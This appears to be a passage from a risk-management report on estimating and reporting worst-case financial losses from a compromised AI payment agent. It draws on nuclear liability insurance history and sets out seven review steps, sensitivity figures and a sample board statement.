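*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) gives premiums from 1973, which allow a fair test because insurers set them before the accident. Insurers charged $1,625 a year per $1 million of cover for the part of a liability claim between $20 million and $40 million. Expenses took 42%, which left about $942 for claims, enough to pay out $1 million once in 1,060 years. The claims from Three Mile Island came to $25 million, after about 500 reactor-years. The government-commissioned study implied a claim of that size only once in 33,000 reactor-years. The insurers were therefore wrong by a factor of about two, and the official study by a factor of 66.

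The accident is strong evidence against the official figure, but it doesn't show that the insurers were right to within a factor of two, or even five. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years would have been 38% at the insurers' implied rate, 10% at a rate of 1 in 5,000, and only 1.5% at 1 in 33,000.

The insurers can't have derived their figure from statistics, because they had no accidents of that kind to count. Wood writes that they relied on judgement. The price for the highest layers of cover was partly a minimum charge. The manager of the insurance pools said that no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The insurers also covered no more than $95 million per accident, which limited what they could lose if they were wrong, so their prices don't measure how bad the worst accident could be.

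*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes regular inspections by specialist engineers, which were needed because claims data were so scarce. Insurers can add a surcharge after an inspection, and these surcharges agree reasonably well with other safety ratings of the same plants, which suggests inspectors could tell a better plant from a worse one. But Chernick and colleagues describe liability premiums that varied mainly with a plant's size and location, which anyone could look up. Inspections may also have prevented accidents, although Taylor says nobody can measure how much of the improvement in safety came from the regulator, the industry's own safety body or the individual companies.

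The nuclear record supports inspecting agents more than it supports putting a rate on them. An inspector can find out whether the distributor's agent can raise its own payment cap and whether one company's controls are better than another's, but these findings don't give the yearly chance of an attack. Thieves may well also choose the worst-run agent to attack, whereas nobody chooses which plant has a reactor accident. Trout and colleagues themselves say that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

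### Checking the calculation

A reviewer who accepts that an estimate is worth having can test it in seven steps, starting with the cheapest.

The first test is to reproduce the number from its inputs. For the distributor this takes a minute, because the $31 million is the sum of three simple multiplications. For a vendor's model, the reviewer needs the list of policies, the model version and all the settings, and should get the same total from a second run. The estimate fails if the total differs and nobody can explain why, or if it includes an undocumented adjustment.

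Next, the reviewer varies the three inputs that matter most, first one at a time and then together, using a plausible range for each. Adding 10% to everything would hide that some inputs are far less certain than others.

| Input | Value used | High value | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days before false payments stop | 3 | 15 | $55m |
| Cost per exposed record | $50 | $160 | $75m |
| Days of interruption | 5 | 20 | $46m |
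| All three | | | $114m |

The last total is higher than the $80 million for a failed cap, which kept the cost at $50 per record. A reviewer can reasonably reject $160 per record for a file this large, but the estimator should have to argue for rejecting it. For a whole portfolio, the tail index would usually be one of the three inputs. An estimate fails this check if a plausible change to a poorly supported input would reverse the decision and the estimator didn't say so.

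The third step is to recalculate the loss with each safeguard removed in turn. Without the bank's cap, the distributor's loss rises to $80 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised nuclear risk studies for skipping this kind of test. The studies assumed that plants always met the safety rules, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. The reviewer should also remove together any safeguards that could fail for the same reason, such as a payment cap and a fraud alert that one administrator's password can switch off. It is a bad sign if removing an untested safeguard sharply raises the loss. If the loss doesn't change, the safeguard may never have been part of the calculation.

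### Looking for what is missing

The fourth step is to ask what event could cause a loss larger than the estimate. The distributor's $80 million includes all $40 million in its accounts, but suppose it also has a $30 million credit line that its payment software can draw on automatically. A thief who emptied the accounts could then draw on the credit line too, bringing the loss to $110 million. The estimate is not a maximum if somebody can name a larger loss that no limit prevents and no informed reviewer would dismiss. Failing to think of one is weak evidence unless the people who run the payment system took part in the search.

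The fifth is to compare the estimates of independent teams, which should start from the same facts about the company but not see each other's results. NRC (1983), the US nuclear regulator, describes an industry team that reviewed a government-sponsored study and concluded that the study had overestimated the frequency of severe reactor accidents by a factor of 30. Part of the difference arose because the industry team counted reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the warning incidents from 1979 to 1982. It also gave credit for safety improvements made after earlier accidents.

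The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Four compromises in 400 deployment-years give a rate of 1%. If somebody adds 200 newer deployment-years without looking for newer compromises, the rate falls to 0.67% and the agents appear to have become safer. A large gap between two teams' estimates is useful if they can trace it to a choice like this; otherwise it is a sign of failure. Close agreement can also be a bad sign if both teams used the same vendor's model. Different vendors' models have produced estimates for the same market that differ by a factor of two.

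The sixth step is to look for events left out because no data existed. Wood points out that such an omission can only make the estimated probability of an accident too low. Taylor concedes that the data behind the 1992 review didn't include earthquakes, floods or high winds. According to Trout, life insurers had included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered business interruption hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

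A bigger event catalogue doesn't necessarily make an estimate more trustworthy. The Decoder reports that the modelling firm Fathom trained an AI system on about 1,000 years of simulated climate and used it to generate tens of thousands more. Fathom's scientific director warned that such tools can invent nonsense, and other events may look plausible but break the laws of physics. For agents, the reviewer should ask for a list of events the estimator considered but couldn't price, such as false emails to the distributor's suppliers. The estimate fails if the estimator counted those events as zero without disclosing it.

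Finally, the estimate needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner. Six months is a reasonable starting point for an agent that handles money. A new model, tool or permission should trigger a new estimate immediately, as should a change to the bank's cap or an attack on another company that uses the same connector. If nobody knows which version of the model the estimate covers, it is probably out of date.

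### How to report the result

A bare figure for the distributor would read: "The maximum loss from the payment agent is $31 million." A more useful statement is still short enough for a board paper:

> One compromise of the accounts-payable agent could cost the company $31 million to $80 million over 12 months, before insurance. The lower figure assumes that the bank's $2 million daily cap holds, staff stop the payments within three days, and the interruption lasts five days. The higher figure assumes that the cap fails, thieves take all $40 million in the accounts, and the interruption lasts 20 days. Both assume that 400,000 customer records leak at a cost of $50 each and that the company recovers nothing. The finance team puts the yearly chance of an $80 million loss between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 200, based on judgement rather than measurement. The figures exclude false emails to suppliers,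 customers who leave, and any spread to the warehouse system. They expire on May 31, 2027, or earlier if the agent gets a new model, tool or permission or the bank changes its cap.

A director could easily take the bare figure, though accurate, for the most the company can lose under any conditions. The longer version shows how much the figure depends on the bank's cap, so a reader would naturally ask when someone last tested the cap. It also shows an insurer that the figure is the company's whole loss rather than the part a policy would pay.

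People will still copy the number into a slide and leave out the rest. If the slide has room for only one line, it should be "$31 million if the bank's cap holds, $80 million if it fails, excluding any spread to other systems".
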